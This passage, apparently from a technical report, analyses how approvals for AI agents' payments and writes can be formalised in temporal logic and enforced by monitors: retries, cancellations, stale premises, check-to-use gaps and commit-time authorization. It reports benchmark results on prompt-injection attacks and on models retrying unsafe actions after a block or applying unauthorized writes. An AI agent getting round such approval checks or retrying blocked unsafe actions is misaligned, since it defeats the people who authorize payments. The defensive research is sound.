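Wilson and colleagues also add two weaker, one-way guarantees to the hierarchy, variants of which researchers had already discussed, and prove how they relate to the existing ones. In ordinary web browsing, the browser verifies the server's identity but the server does not know who the client is, so weak agreement fails even if both sides agree on all the data. One-way injective agreement still requires shared data and single use, but does not require that the other party knew whom it was dealing with. It fits an approval screen that shows Ana the payment without naming the agent that asked. Either of two agents could then use her approval, but not both. For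 her to approve a payment by a particular agent, the screen must name that agent.

The identifiers, the order of events and the single use all still apply when a person approves the action, because software can check them. Agreement on the data applies only in part. The programs in Casper compare each value they receive with the one they already have, but Ana will not compare two random 128-bit numbers, so her phone has to do it. Her signature also does not show that she understood the payment. Abadi and Needham similarly note, about programs, that a signature on material that is already encrypted is no evidence that the signer knew the content.

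Injective agreement can also hold when a person approves the same payment twice by mistake. Suppose the agent requests the same payment twice, as k1 and k2. Ana sees an identical card a minute after approving the first and assumes that her click did not register. She approves again, and S17 receives 960 euros under two valid confirmations. A line on the card such as "You approved an identical payment at 10:00" would help her, though a program in a protocol would never need it.

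### Retrying a payment that timed out

Suppose the gateway sends the payment at 10:03 and receives no answer from the bank. Either the message never arrived, or the bank paid and its reply was lost. The gateway's trace is the same in both cases, so the firm has to decide in advance whether a retry may use the same confirmation.

| Rule for k1 | Message never arrived | Bank paid, reply lost |
|---|---|---|
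| Used up when the gateway sends the payment | S17 gets nothing unless Ana approves again | S17 gets 480 euros, or 960 if Ana approves again |
| Used up only when the bank reports success | The retry pays 480 euros | The retry pays a second 480 euros |
| Retry with k1, and the bank recognizes k1 | The retry pays 480 euros | The bank returns the earlier result, and S17 keeps 480 euros |

The most cautious choice is to use up k1 on sending, as EffectMatch does with its approvals. This guarantees at most one payment per confirmation, but Ana may not know whether the payment went through. If she approves it again, she can cause a double payment unless someone first checks with the bank.

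The retry with k1 gives the right amount in both cases, but it requires the bank's cooperation. The gateway sends k1 with the payment, and the bank executes only the first message that contains it. Engineers call such a value an idempotency key. The single use then applies to the effect at the bank instead of the number of messages, so the trace needs a separate event, retry(k, a), for sending the same payment again:

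G ∀k ∀a (retry(k, a) → O[0,d] confirm(k, a) ∧ Y O act(k, a))

A retry must use the same k and the same arguments as the first attempt, and it must be sent while the confirmation is still fresh. The time limit matters because the first message may have been lost, in which case a retry at 10:07 would pay S17 seven minutes after Ana's approval. After 10:05, the gateway should ask the bank for the payment's status instead of retrying, and ask Ana to confirm again if the bank has no record of it. The bank must remember k1 for longer than the gateway may retry, or it would treat a late retry as a new payment.

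The gateway should also handle retries itself. If it passes the timeout to the language model as an ordinary error, the model may request the payment again and receive a new identifier, k2. The bank would have no record of k2, so it would pay a second time once Ana approved. An error message such as "outcome unknown, do not request again" may make a repeat request less likely, but the gateway can enforce the limit by holding any request for the same payment until it has determined the outcome of k1.

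## Changes that cancel a confirmation

Even with a time limit and single use, the agent can still pay S17 after Ana has withdrawn her approval or a fact behind it has changed. The operator S ("since") closes this gap:

G ∀k ∀a (act(k, a) → (¬cancel(k)) S confirm(k, a))

Every action needs a confirmation under its own identifier, and that identifier must not have been cancelled since. In the trace below, Ana confirms the payment at 10:00, and a colleague replaces S17's bank account at 10:02.

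| Time | Event | (¬cancel(k1)) S confirm(k1, a) | (¬cancel(k2)) S confirm(k2, a) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | confirm(k1, a) | true | false | – |
| 10:02 | new account on file: cancel(k1) | false | false | – |
| 10:03 | act(k1, a) | false | false | blocked |
| 10:04 | confirm(k2, a) | false | true | – |
| 10:05 | act(k2, a) | false | true | allowed |

At 10:03, only the cancellation stops the payment. The confirmation is three minutes old, unused and matches the call exactly, so it would pass the hash check, the five-minute window and the single-use rule.

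A new confirmation restores permission, in this case under k2. The second card shows Ana the new account, so she can refuse if S17 never announced a change.

To restore permission, the user must confirm again, and answering a related question does not count as confirmation. In the customer-service system of *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a changed action or consequence requires a new display and a new approval. If a customer supplies the missing reason for a cancellation, the system still asks them to approve the cancellation itself.

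The clause has a gap at the start. If the request appears on Ana's screen at 10:00, the account changes at 10:01 and she approves the old details at 10:02, the cancellation comes before the confirmation and has no effect. The period without cancellations should begin when the software displays the request:

(¬cancel(k)) S (confirm(k, a) ∧ ((¬cancel(k)) S shown(k, a)))

This version also handles logs that group a confirmation and a later cancellation at one position. The shorter clause is true at that position despite the cancellation, because a confirmation at the current position is enough to satisfy S.

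### Events that should cancel

A log rarely contains an event named cancel(k1). The supplier database records a new account number, and some program has to work out which confirmations that affects. One way is to store with each confirmation a list dep(k) of the things it relied on, and to define

cancel(k) = withdraw(k) ∨ ∃r (change(r) ∧ r ∈ dep(k))

where ∨ means "or" and r is any recorded item, such as an invoice or a spending limit.

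| Kind of event | Example for the payment to S17 |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal by the person | Ana taps "cancel" on her phone |
| Change to the target | A colleague replaces the account on file |
| Change to a premise | S17 corrects the invoice to 430 euros |
| Tightened policy | The firm lowers Ana's limit from 1,000 to 400 euros |
| New untrusted content | The agent reads a stranger's e-mail before it pays |

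A withdrawal can also come from someone above the approver. In the example that opens *ResidualAuth* (2026), an agent schedules a data export, and the organization then revokes its grant to the agent's manager. The export must stop if it depended entirely on that grant, but may go ahead if an independent grant also supports it. Before the revocation, the current permissions are the same in both cases, so a monitor that stores only those permissions can't distinguish them. The monitor therefore has to store who granted which permission to whom, or at least preserve every difference that could affect a later decision.

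A premise may concern something that isn't in the call. In the EffectMatch study, Zhang and colleagues describe a case where payment of invoice 4711 is approved and the firm then blocks the vendor. The call is unchanged, but the approval no longer authorizes it.

A policy change needs to cancel a confirmation only if it makes a rule stricter. Some products may cancel confirmations after other policy changes too. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules for Amazon's agent platform AgentCore that can require an approval earlier in the same session, within a time window. *Matoi* (Wang, 2026) reports that policy changes on that platform can invalidate such sessions. The approvals recorded in them presumably become invalid too.

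The agent itself can change too. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, list six kinds of change that can make an old permission stale, including a switch to another model, a new tool, a new subagent and a weaker sandbox. Starting a new phase of a task can also matter, since an agent that moves from testing code to publishing it needs more authority even though none of its parts has changed. They propose fixing a list of acceptable changes when the user gives permission. Any other change would suspend the permission. The paper presents a formal model and does not measure how often such changes occur.

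The events have to come from the systems where the changes happen, because the agent may not notice the changes. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a test in which an agent read a shop's configuration file, which set the threshold for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view. The old value was still in the agent's conversation, so when asked about an order of 60, the agent answered that the order did not qualify. A trace that contained only this agent's tool calls would have no event for the change, so (¬cancel(k)) S confirm(k, a) would stay true.

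### The precedent in code review

Programmers have for years used the rule that a change cancels an earlier approval. On GitHub, a developer proposes changes in a pull request, and a reviewer approves them before they enter the main code. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes the danger that a developer or an attacker can add different code after the approval, just before the merge.

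According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can choose to dismiss stale approvals. GitHub records the diff, the exact set of changed lines, when a reviewer approves. If a later push alters the diff, GitHub dismisses the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. In 2023, GitHub extended the dismissal to changes in the merge base, the last version shared by the proposal and the main code (*Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests*). The approval thus also depends on the code around the changed lines.

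GitHub also offers a compromise for pull requests with many reviewers. Older approvals stay valid, but someone other than the author of the latest push must approve that push. GitHub recommends dismissing all older approvals for projects worried about people slipping unapproved content into an approved request.

According to GitLab's *Merge request approval settings*, new changes remove all approvals by default. To avoid needless removals, GitLab compares a fingerprint of the changes, which can stay the same when a developer only moves the work onto a newer version of the main code. A project can also choose a finer rule that removes only the approvals of "code owners", the people responsible for particular files, when a new commit changes their files. Under this rule, dep(k) in the notation above contains the approver's own files.

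A customer's request on GitLab's tracker, *All configuring Remove approvals by Code Owners if their files changed*, describes problems with both settings. Removing all approvals worked reasonably well with one approver, but collecting several again took significant effort. The selective setting removed no approvals in a project without a file that lists the owners. Similarly, if dep(k) were empty at Ana's firm, no change could cancel her confirmation.

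### Reconfirmation after untrusted content

ContrAgent (Xiao et al., September 2026) applies temporal logic to the last kind of event in the table. Each of its rules is a contract with an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behavior. Both are formulas over finite traces. They use the forward-looking operator U ("until"), where φ U ψ means that ψ holds now or later and φ holds at every position until then. Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed set of states and may move from one to another at each event.

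One rule in the paper's appendix requires that an agent which has read untrusted content get a reconfirmation before it sends anything. With the tool names written out, its formula is

(¬Call(send) U Call(reconfirm)) ∨ G ¬Call(send)

Under the formula, the agent may not send anything before it calls reconfirm. The automaton starts in a waiting state. A reconfirm call moves it to "satisfied", a send call moves it to "violated", and it never leaves either state. The formula has no term for reading untrusted content, so it gives a different result from the rule stated in words on two of these four traces.

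| Trace | Rule in words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| read untrusted e-mail, send | violated | violated |
| read untrusted e-mail, reconfirm, send | satisfied | satisfied |
| reconfirm, read untrusted e-mail, send | violated | satisfied |
| send, with no untrusted content read | satisfied | violated |

One early confirmation satisfies the formula for good, just as it satisfies the naive rule. Xiao and colleagues checked the formula on a minimal violating trace and a compliant one, and it judged both correctly, but such a pair need not include either problem case. A small change repairs it:

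G(Call(read) → ((¬Call(send) U Call(reconfirm)) ∨ G ¬Call(send)))

where Call(read) means that the agent reads untrusted content. Every such reading now starts a new waiting period, so it acts as a cancelling event.

The paper attributes its results on AgentDojo and on R-Judge, a set of 571 recorded agent conversations labelled safe or unsafe, to this contract. On AgentDojo, however, the check it describes depends on where a value came from. It treats a value as untrusted if a tool's output introduced it and the user had not named it. It blocks any call with side effects whose target is untrusted and not one the task legitimately needs.

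| Test | Without ContrAgent | With ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 22 models: successful attacks | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, main attack: successful attacks | 47.7% | 11.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o: harmless tasks completed | 72.6% | 71.8% |

On R-Judge, ContrAgent scored 91.8% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with about 89% for human judges. These results are good for a check that takes a fraction of a millisecond per call, but they are weaker evidence for reconfirmation. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo runs up to the first blocked call, so nobody was asked for a second approval or gave one. The list of legitimate targets also came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a firm would not have.

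Applied literally, the rule could also produce many confirmation prompts, since an agent that handles invoices, for example, reads text from outsiders all day. A narrower rule would cancel only the approvals whose payee or amount came from that text, which would be closer to what ContrAgent did on AgentDojo.

### Which changes matter

Every definition of cancel(k) must separate changes that matter from those that do not. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, by Zheng, Long and colleagues (September 2026), measures how well three common checks do this. In its main example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot, which makes it the official copy. The agent has read that the snapshot passed validation, that policy allows the promotion and that the record is at version 17, but something changes before the write.

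| Change | "Any change" guard | "New version" guard | "Failed condition" guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation now fails, version 18 | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Audit field updated, version 18 | blocks | blocks | allows |
| Note written in another table, still version 17 | blocks | allows | allows |

The "any change" guard checks whether a counter for the whole system has changed. The "new version" guard checks whether the version of the one record that the agent read has changed. The "failed condition" guard checks only the facts that make the promotion safe: the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows the promotion, and the data are intact.

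The researchers compared the guards using ShiftGuard, a test setup that pairs harmful changes with harmless ones and replays the same proposed actions under each guard. It covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job or granting a role. The researchers also implemented these operations on a PostgreSQL database, where a second program changed the data just before each write. With no guard, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe.

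| Guard | Unsafe writes under the declared conditions | Harmless changes blocked, of 1,600 | Undeclared hazards let through, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | none | 100% | 2 |
| New version | none | 80% | 2 |
| Failed condition | none | none | 5 |

The 80% depends on the mix of changes in the test, because this guard blocks exactly the harmless changes that advance the record's version. The order of the three guards and the last column are more informative.

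The five hazards were situations that the written conditions did not cover. In one, the operation deletes a file that nothing refers to, but a new reference to the file appeared in another table after the agent's read. In another, the operation grants a role based on an approval. The condition required the status "approved", which was still there, but a separate field recorded that the approval had expired. The "failed condition" guard let all five hazards through in every trial. The other two guards stopped the three that changed the record itself, though without identifying why the change mattered. Unlike a condition check, a version check can therefore catch a problem that nobody thought to write down.

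The study also compared two sources for the version number. In one setup, the software that runs the agent's tools (the runtime) recorded the version when it served the read; in the other, the model wrote the expected version into its proposal. Across 3,456 proposals from three small open models, the guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the model's number and in none when it used the runtime's.

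The failures came mostly from Phi-4-mini, which wrote a version number other than the one it had been given in 43.7% of its proposals. If the model writes 18 instead of 17 and a harmful change then moves the record to version 18, the numbers match and the write goes through. The models that copied the number correctly caused unsafe writes in at most 1.1% of decisions. A stronger model would probably copy the number more reliably, but the runtime already has it, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

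### Rechecking only what changed

A system can combine the two approaches by having a change trigger a check instead of automatically cancelling the confirmation. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that has proposed an £80 refund and is waiting for approval. The refund relies on five premises: the order has arrived, it is defective, nobody has refunded it, £80 is within the agent's £100 limit, and the agent is authorized to refund it. Each of the following changes gives some record a new version.

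| Change during the wait | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Update the name and keep the refund |
| The limit falls to 90 | Keep the refund |
| Someone corrects the record: no defect | Reconsider the task |
| The limit falls to 50 | Block |
| Another worker issues the refund | Block |

The ATR system stores links from each piece of data to the premises that depend on it, and after a change it tests only those premises. In 210,000 simulated runs, a rule that restarted planning after any version change did so after all 84,000 harmless changes. ATR restarted planning after none of them and released no invalid action. The runs repeat 15 cases whose correct answers the developers had written into the rules, so they show that the mechanism works but not whether people can list the right premises. When the researchers randomly deleted the one decisive link in 1%, 5% and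 10% of unsafe cases, ATR let through 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases.

Matoi, published in October 2026, analyzes what a workflow will do and records which inputs the analysis read. It reuses the result if none of those inputs has changed and repeats the analysis if one has. This avoids both discarding all earlier work after any change and trusting an old approval because the action's name is the same. Matoi checks anew each time whether the permission still stands, whether policy still allows the action and whether enough of the budget remains.

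In Wang's example, the workflow refunds 73 dollars and notifies an internal helpdesk. Changing the dashboard's color theme leaves the analysis valid because the analysis did not use it. Lowering the refund to 50 dollars requires a new analysis, though the existing permission may still cover it. If the policy ceiling drops to 40 dollars, the analysis remains correct, but Matoi refuses the refund.

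Wang compared four strategies on 35 hand-written cases, 6 of which the system should allow.

| Strategy | Wrongly allowed, of 29 | Wrongly refused, of 6 | Analyses attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the action's name | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse after any change | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Analyze every time | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Reanalyze if an input changed | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The one wrong refusal in the third row occurred because the analyzer was unavailable. Matoi could use its stored result instead. In a later test with identical inputs, reuse reduced total computing time by only 3.49% in JavaScript and 1.79% in Python. Matoi also fails if its list of inputs is incomplete. In a separate case, a hidden setting outside the list caused an unauthorized data export, and the model allowed it.

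For a confirmation, the larger benefit would be fewer requests to the person. If the analysis after a change gives the same effect that Ana approved, the system has nothing new to show her. However, she may have relied on a fact that no system records, such as a promise S17 made by phone. Neither ATR nor Matoi can detect that such a premise has failed, so Ana also needs an easy way to withdraw her confirmation.

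The system can test ordinary facts by their current values, but it should record withdrawals as events that only a new confirmation can reverse. If a colleague changes S17's account by mistake and restores it a minute later, a check of current values allows the payment, whereas the clause with S requires a new confirmation. Allowing the payment is reasonable if the account is right again. For withdrawals, however, Wang points out that matching values do not prove that someone has reissued a revoked permission.

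### The price of cancelling too often

Each unnecessary cancellation means Ana has to confirm again. If cancelling changes arrive at a constant rate μ, as in the model for the freshness window, an approval remains valid through a wait of length t with probability e^(−μt), so Ana has to confirm e^(μt) times on average before the payment goes out. With a ten-minute wait and a supplier database that someone edits every five minutes, she has to confirm about 7.4 times per payment if any change cancels her approval. If only edits to S17's record cancel it, and these occur once per eight-hour day, the average is 1.02.

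Zheng and colleagues measured a similar effect with 16 programs writing to the database at once. As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of all attempts that the version check needlessly blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. In Ana's firm, each of these blocks could produce a new card with the same payee, amount and account as the last one, and Ana may give each card less attention as the requests repeat.

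Some of the extra requests would come from the agent's reaction to a block. In another test, the researchers blocked actions that had actually become unsafe and recorded whether the models tried them again.

| What the model received after the block | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| "The version changed", with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% |
| "The version changed", with the current data | 26.6% |
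| "A condition failed", with the current data | 5.2% |
| The condition that failed and its current value | 1.6% |

If the agent received the vaguest message and every retry led to a new approval request, the approver would see nearly half of these unsafe actions again. A message such as "the account on file for S17 changed at 10:02" gives the agent a reason to investigate the change before it asks Ana again.

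## The complete rule and the moment at which it is checked

Each clause so far stops one kind of misuse. Combined, they form a single rule:

G ∀k ∀a (act(k, a) → ∃u [ O[0,d] (confirm(u, k, a) ∧ entitled(u, a)) ∧ Y((¬cancel(k) ∧ ¬∃b act(k, b)) S confirm(u, k, a)) ])

Whenever the system executes action a under identifier k, some person u must satisfy both halves of the bracket. The O half requires that u confirmed exactly a under k, at most d ago, and was entitled to approve it at that moment. The Y half requires that, since the confirmation, nobody has cancelled k and the system has executed nothing under it. A firm that approves effects instead of calls would compare sets of changes here, but the rule's structure would stay the same.

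As in the single-use clause, Y moves the test to the event before the payment, so the payment does not count as its own earlier use.

The rule needs the O half because a shorter version, with the time limit attached to S, would make the monitor measure the approval's age at the previous event instead of at the payment. Suppose Ana confirms at 10:00 and nothing else happens until the agent pays at 10:20. The previous event is the confirmation itself, and the approval's age at that point is zero, so the payment would pass a five-minute limit.

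### Two assumptions

The formula assumes that each position in the trace contains one event. If a log groups events with the same timestamp, two payments under k1 at the same position would both pass, because neither comes before the other. A withdrawal at the same position as the payment would also have no effect. Basin, Jugé and colleagues make a similar assumption in an example in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, where actions never happen simultaneously. A gateway can ensure that each position has one event by numbering the events as it records them.

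The formula also assumes that each identifier belongs to one request and is confirmed at most once. S covers only the events since the latest confirmation. If Ana's phone has poor reception and sends her answer twice, the trace could be confirm(ana, k1, a), act(k1, a), confirm(ana, k1, a), act(k1, a), and the formula would accept both payments. The gateway therefore has to close each request at its first answer and ignore any later one.

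### Eight traces

In the table, a is pay(S17, 480) and d is five minutes. Ana may approve the payment, but her colleague Ben may not. The truth values and the result refer to the last event of each trace.

| Case | Trace | O half | Y half | Result | Clause responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10:00 confirm(ana, k1, a); 10:03 act(k1, a) | true | true | allowed | – |
| No confirmation | 10:03 act(k1, a) | false | false | blocked | confirm |
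| Changed amount | 10:00 confirm(ana, k1, a); 10:03 act(k1, pay(S17, 4800)) | false | false | blocked | the same a in confirm and act |
| Too late | 10:00 confirm(ana, k1, a); 10:07 act(k1, a) | false | true | blocked | the window [0,d] |
| Second use | 10:00 confirm(ana, k1, a); 10:03 act(k1, a); 10:04 act(k1, a) | true | false | blocked | ¬∃b act(k, b) |
| Cancelled | 10:00 confirm(ana, k1, a); 10:02 cancel(k1); 10:03 act(k1, a) | true | false | blocked | ¬cancel(k) |
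| Wrong approver | 10:00 confirm(ben, k1, a); 10:03 act(k1, a) | false | true | blocked | entitled(u, a) |
| Cancelled and confirmed again | 10:00 confirm(ana, k1, a); 10:02 cancel(k1); 10:04 confirm(ana, k2, a); 10:05 act(k2, a) | true | true | allowed | – |

The rule needs both halves. The O half alone would allow the second use and the cancelled payment, and the Y half alone would allow the late payment and Ben's approval.

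The monitor must not record a blocked attempt as an act event, because the system did not execute it. If the monitor recorded it, the blocked payment of 4,800 euros would use up k1, and the monitor would then refuse the payment of 480 euros that Ana approved.

### What the monitor has to store

The monitor keeps one row for each open confirmation. The row holds the identifier, the approver, the time, and the action or its hash. With a 256-bit hash and a 128-bit identifier, a row takes about a hundred bytes.

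| Event | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| confirm(u, k, a) | If request k is open and u is entitled to approve a, adds a row. Closes the request in either case. |
| cancel(k) | Deletes the row for k. If Ana has not answered yet, closes the request. |
| The agent proposes a under k | Looks for a row with k and a that is at most d old. If there is one, deletes it and executes the call. Otherwise blocks the call. |
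| Time passes | Deletes rows older than d. |

Closing an unanswered request is slightly stricter than the formula and covers a change that arrives while Ana is still reading. If the monitor has to compute cancellations itself, each row also needs the list dep(k).

The monitor keeps the same table of ages as for the freshness window, but it also drops a row when the condition before S fails, as Basin and colleagues defined for S in 2008. An untimed formula without arguments needs two bits of memory per part, and time limits generally require more. According to *Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (2026), timed operators need sets of intervals that vary in size. The confirmation rule needs only one timestamp per row because each identifier has only one confirmation.

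The monitor can fill these rows only if the trace contains the data. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, the actor, the object, the recipient, an approval identifier and a session identifier. None of the three attack benchmarks they examined records real timestamps, so they wrote their own logs to test timed rules. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, the MonPoly monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and allowed another after the user consented again. On a log of events in a smart building, it flagged all 6 violations and cleared all 7 compliant actions. One of the building's rules uses S to allow a temperature setting above 28 degrees only while maintenance mode is on. Existing tools can evaluate the parts of the confirmation rule, but these logs do not measure how often agents would break it.

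The monitor can enforce the rule without controlling every event in it. Basin and colleagues distinguish events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe, such as clock ticks and changes of role. A trace can violate the confirmation rule only at an act event, which the monitor can prevent by refusing the call. By contrast, no monitor of this kind can enforce "every confirmed payment goes out within ten minutes", because the violation happens when the clock advances, which the monitor cannot prevent. Ana's withdrawal is another event the monitor can only observe, so it may arrive just after the monitor has checked the rule.

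### The gap between the check and the payment

Suppose the gateway checks the rule at 10:03:00, Ana withdraws her approval at 10:03:01, and the gateway makes the payment at 10:03:02. Whether the trace satisfies the rule depends on which moment the gateway logs as act(k1, a).

| Moment logged as act | Order of events | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The check | confirm, act, cancel | satisfied |
| The payment | confirm, cancel, act | violated |

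S17 receives the money in both cases. A gateway that logs the check therefore produces a compliant record of a payment Ana had already withdrawn. For the rule to protect her, "act" has to mean the moment the effect takes place, and the rule has to hold at that moment.

Security engineers call this gap "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for it in 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something an earlier call had read that could change in between. In a set of Slack tasks, the gap between two such calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Merging the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before the next call.

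Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on pages that changed while the agent was planning, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. In one test, the user wanted a ticket if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it but could show $700 by the time it clicked "buy". Their remedy is to check the page immediately before each action, which reduces the gap between reading and acting from seconds to roughly a hundred milliseconds. Some gap remains because a browser has no way to freeze a page between the check and the click.

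A shorter gap helps against accidental changes. If a relevant change happens once an hour on average, one would fall within a 1.70-second gap for about one payment in 2,100, and within a 0.07-second gap for about one in 51,000. Shortening the gap helps less against an attacker who can choose when the change happens, such as the owner of a web page.

Closing the gap requires the check and the write to be atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between them. In a database, a single transaction can find the row for k1, delete it and record the payment while it holds a lock. If Ana's withdrawal comes first, the transaction finds no row and makes no payment. Otherwise, the withdrawal waits until the payment is complete. When Santos-Grueiro tested a write with such a lock, a withdrawal that arrived after the check had to wait. Without the lock, the withdrawal took effect but the write still went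 through. For a payment through an outside bank, the check belongs at the last moment when the firm can still hold the payment back.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro, who also collected the 17 advisories about approval failures, calls the requirement commit-time authorization. When an effect becomes permanent, at least one complete and current justification must cover it. A justification has up to five parts, which often come from different systems.

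| Part | Requirement | Example for Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval names the exact effect | Ana's approval of 480 euros to S17 |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are current | The invoice is still at the version she saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The warehouse has recorded the delivery |
| Binding | The request equals the approved effect | Payee, amount and account match |
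| Eligibility | The route to execution is still open | Nobody has stopped this agent run |

Every policy needs a grant and a binding, while the other three parts are optional.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent wants to update a support ticket. Someone gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8. Someone gives approval 4 for that version and later revokes it, but approval 3 remains live.

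| | Is the grant live? | Does the premise match version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | yes | no, it was for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | no, revoked | yes |
| Check that takes each part from any approval | yes | yes |

A monitor that asks whether there is some live grant and some current premise would allow the update. Both facts are genuine and current, yet no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. In logic, the error is a change in the order of two quantifiers. For a justification J and a part p, the correct condition is

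∃J ∀p valid(J, p)

but the pooling check tests only

∀p ∃J valid(J, p)

The remedy is to label every part with the justification it belongs to and to reject combinations whose labels differ. If approval 4 were live, the monitor would still reject the mixture, but it would accept approval 4's own complete justification.

The confirmation formula could fail in the same way if an identifier had two confirmations. Suppose Ana confirms k1 at 10:00, cancels it at 10:01, then loses her authority, and confirms k1 again at 10:02. For a payment at 10:03, the O half would use the confirmation from 10:00 and the Y half would use the one from 10:02, although neither is valid alone. Allowing only one confirmation per identifier forces both halves to refer to the same event.

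Pooling is so far a theoretical risk, seen only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed. In one, he removed the check on names from an adapter for the agent framework LangChain, and the system then applied an update with pooled evidence.

Commit-time authorization is more flexible than the formula in one respect. In the formula, the agent executes the payment under a particular k. CommitGate, Santos-Grueiro's monitor, receives several candidate justifications and selects a complete one. If Ana and the finance director have both approved the payment and Ana withdraws her approval, the director's is enough. The component that makes the change permanent then checks again as part of the write.

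He tested four ways of checking on a browser, a ticket service and a system of several agents, with eight scripted cases each.

| Check | Authorized effects applied, of 12 | Unauthorized effects applied, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Reread the resource just before the write | 12 | 9 |
| Full check inside the write | 12 | 0 |
| CommitGate, then full check inside the write | 12 | 0 |

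Rereading the resource missed all three changes that arrived after a successful check. A correct implementation should produce these zeros, since the cases were scripted to exercise the declared policy. The zeros also show that CommitGate is not necessary for safety if the write already performs the full check. CommitGate mainly lets services share the selection logic and reports which evidence is missing.

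LangChain's approval middleware, a more practical example, makes no new check at execution. In 23 runs where an owner made a change while writes were pending, it applied all 28 writes without authority, while the protected version refused all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the execution, so a more careful model could not have prevented these writes.

An agent can also invalidate its own approval. In another test, all five models put two writes in one message, and both were approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write created version 8, so the approval for the second was no longer valid. LangChain executed the second write in all five cases, and the protected version refused it each time.

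### Approvals held by another service

A single transaction works if the approvals and the payments are in the same database. If Ana's approvals are in a separate service, the payment system cannot lock them while it pays. Asking the approval service just before the payment again leaves a gap between the check and the payment.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a signed permission for this exact effect. The approval service issues it after checking the complete justification, and includes the resource's version, an expiry time and a single-use number. The payment system verifies the reservation and marks it as used in the same transaction as the payment.

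The payment system does not check with the approval service again, so a reservation can remain valid after the user withdraws approval. In a test that used a simple counter as the clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The user withdrew approval at tick 11.

| Tick | First attempt to use the reservation |
|---|---|
| 11, after the withdrawal | accepted |
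| 12 | accepted |
| 13 | refused |

The payment system also refused a second use at any time. If the reservation lasts for τ and each clock is within ε of the true time, the payment can happen at most τ + 2ε after the reservation. With τ = 1 second and ε = 10 milliseconds, a withdrawn approval stays usable for at most 1.02 seconds. The rule "no cancellation since the confirmation" holds when the approval service issues the reservation, but not necessarily when the payment goes out. Immediate withdrawal would require revocable reservations or a joint transaction across both services.

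A very short lifetime limits this risk but makes some valid reservations expire. When sixteen workers shared one desktop program, hardly any finished within 100 milliseconds, because the program took a median of 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. When each worker had its own program on cloud machines, at least 95.5% finished within 100 milliseconds and nearly all within 300. These workers changed different records. When all sixteen tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its write advanced the record's version and the other reservations were for the old version.

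Single use depends on one shared record of used numbers. Wang (2026) points out in *ZeroGate* that two regional databases with separate records could each accept a copy of the same pass. The approval service must also prevent an agent from getting a new reservation each time it presents the same approval. Commit-time authorization prevents this only if the policy requires it to use up the original approval. In EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues assign one execution right to each approval identifier, so presenting the approval again does not create another.

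### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of this design in Lean. In the model, every permanent effect has a complete justification at the moment it is applied, and nobody can use a reservation twice. If the policy also requires a premise and the evidence comes from honest issuers, every effect has a live approval given at the resource's current version.

The proofs rely on conditions that a firm has to establish itself:

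- Every protected write goes through the check, and the check and the write are one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- Issuers are honest, never reuse an identifier, and record the version that was current when the person approved.
- Nobody can forge a signature.
- The clocks stay within the assumed error, and the record of used numbers never loses an entry.
- A resource never returns to an earlier version number.

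The proofs do not cover crashes, policy changes or the Python code implementing the design. Two prototypes with separate approval and resource services also do not meet the condition about honest issuers. In one of them, the premise used the version that the agent had observed instead of the version in the approval's record. The tests kept the two versions equal, so the difference had no effect there.

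An incomplete policy is probably the hardest problem to rule out. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar design that checks a single-use approval again at the point where the effect becomes permanent. On an outside set of test cases, the design preserved all 700 harmless actions but permitted invalid effects in 25% of the attacks, because those attacks broke conditions that it did not check. Santos-Grueiro reports that the study's reimplementation of his approach permitted invalid effects in 44.5% of these attacks, and replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and final check. Both figures concern attacks on facts outside the declared rule, and an atomic check cannot detect such attacks.

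### What agents do when an approval changes

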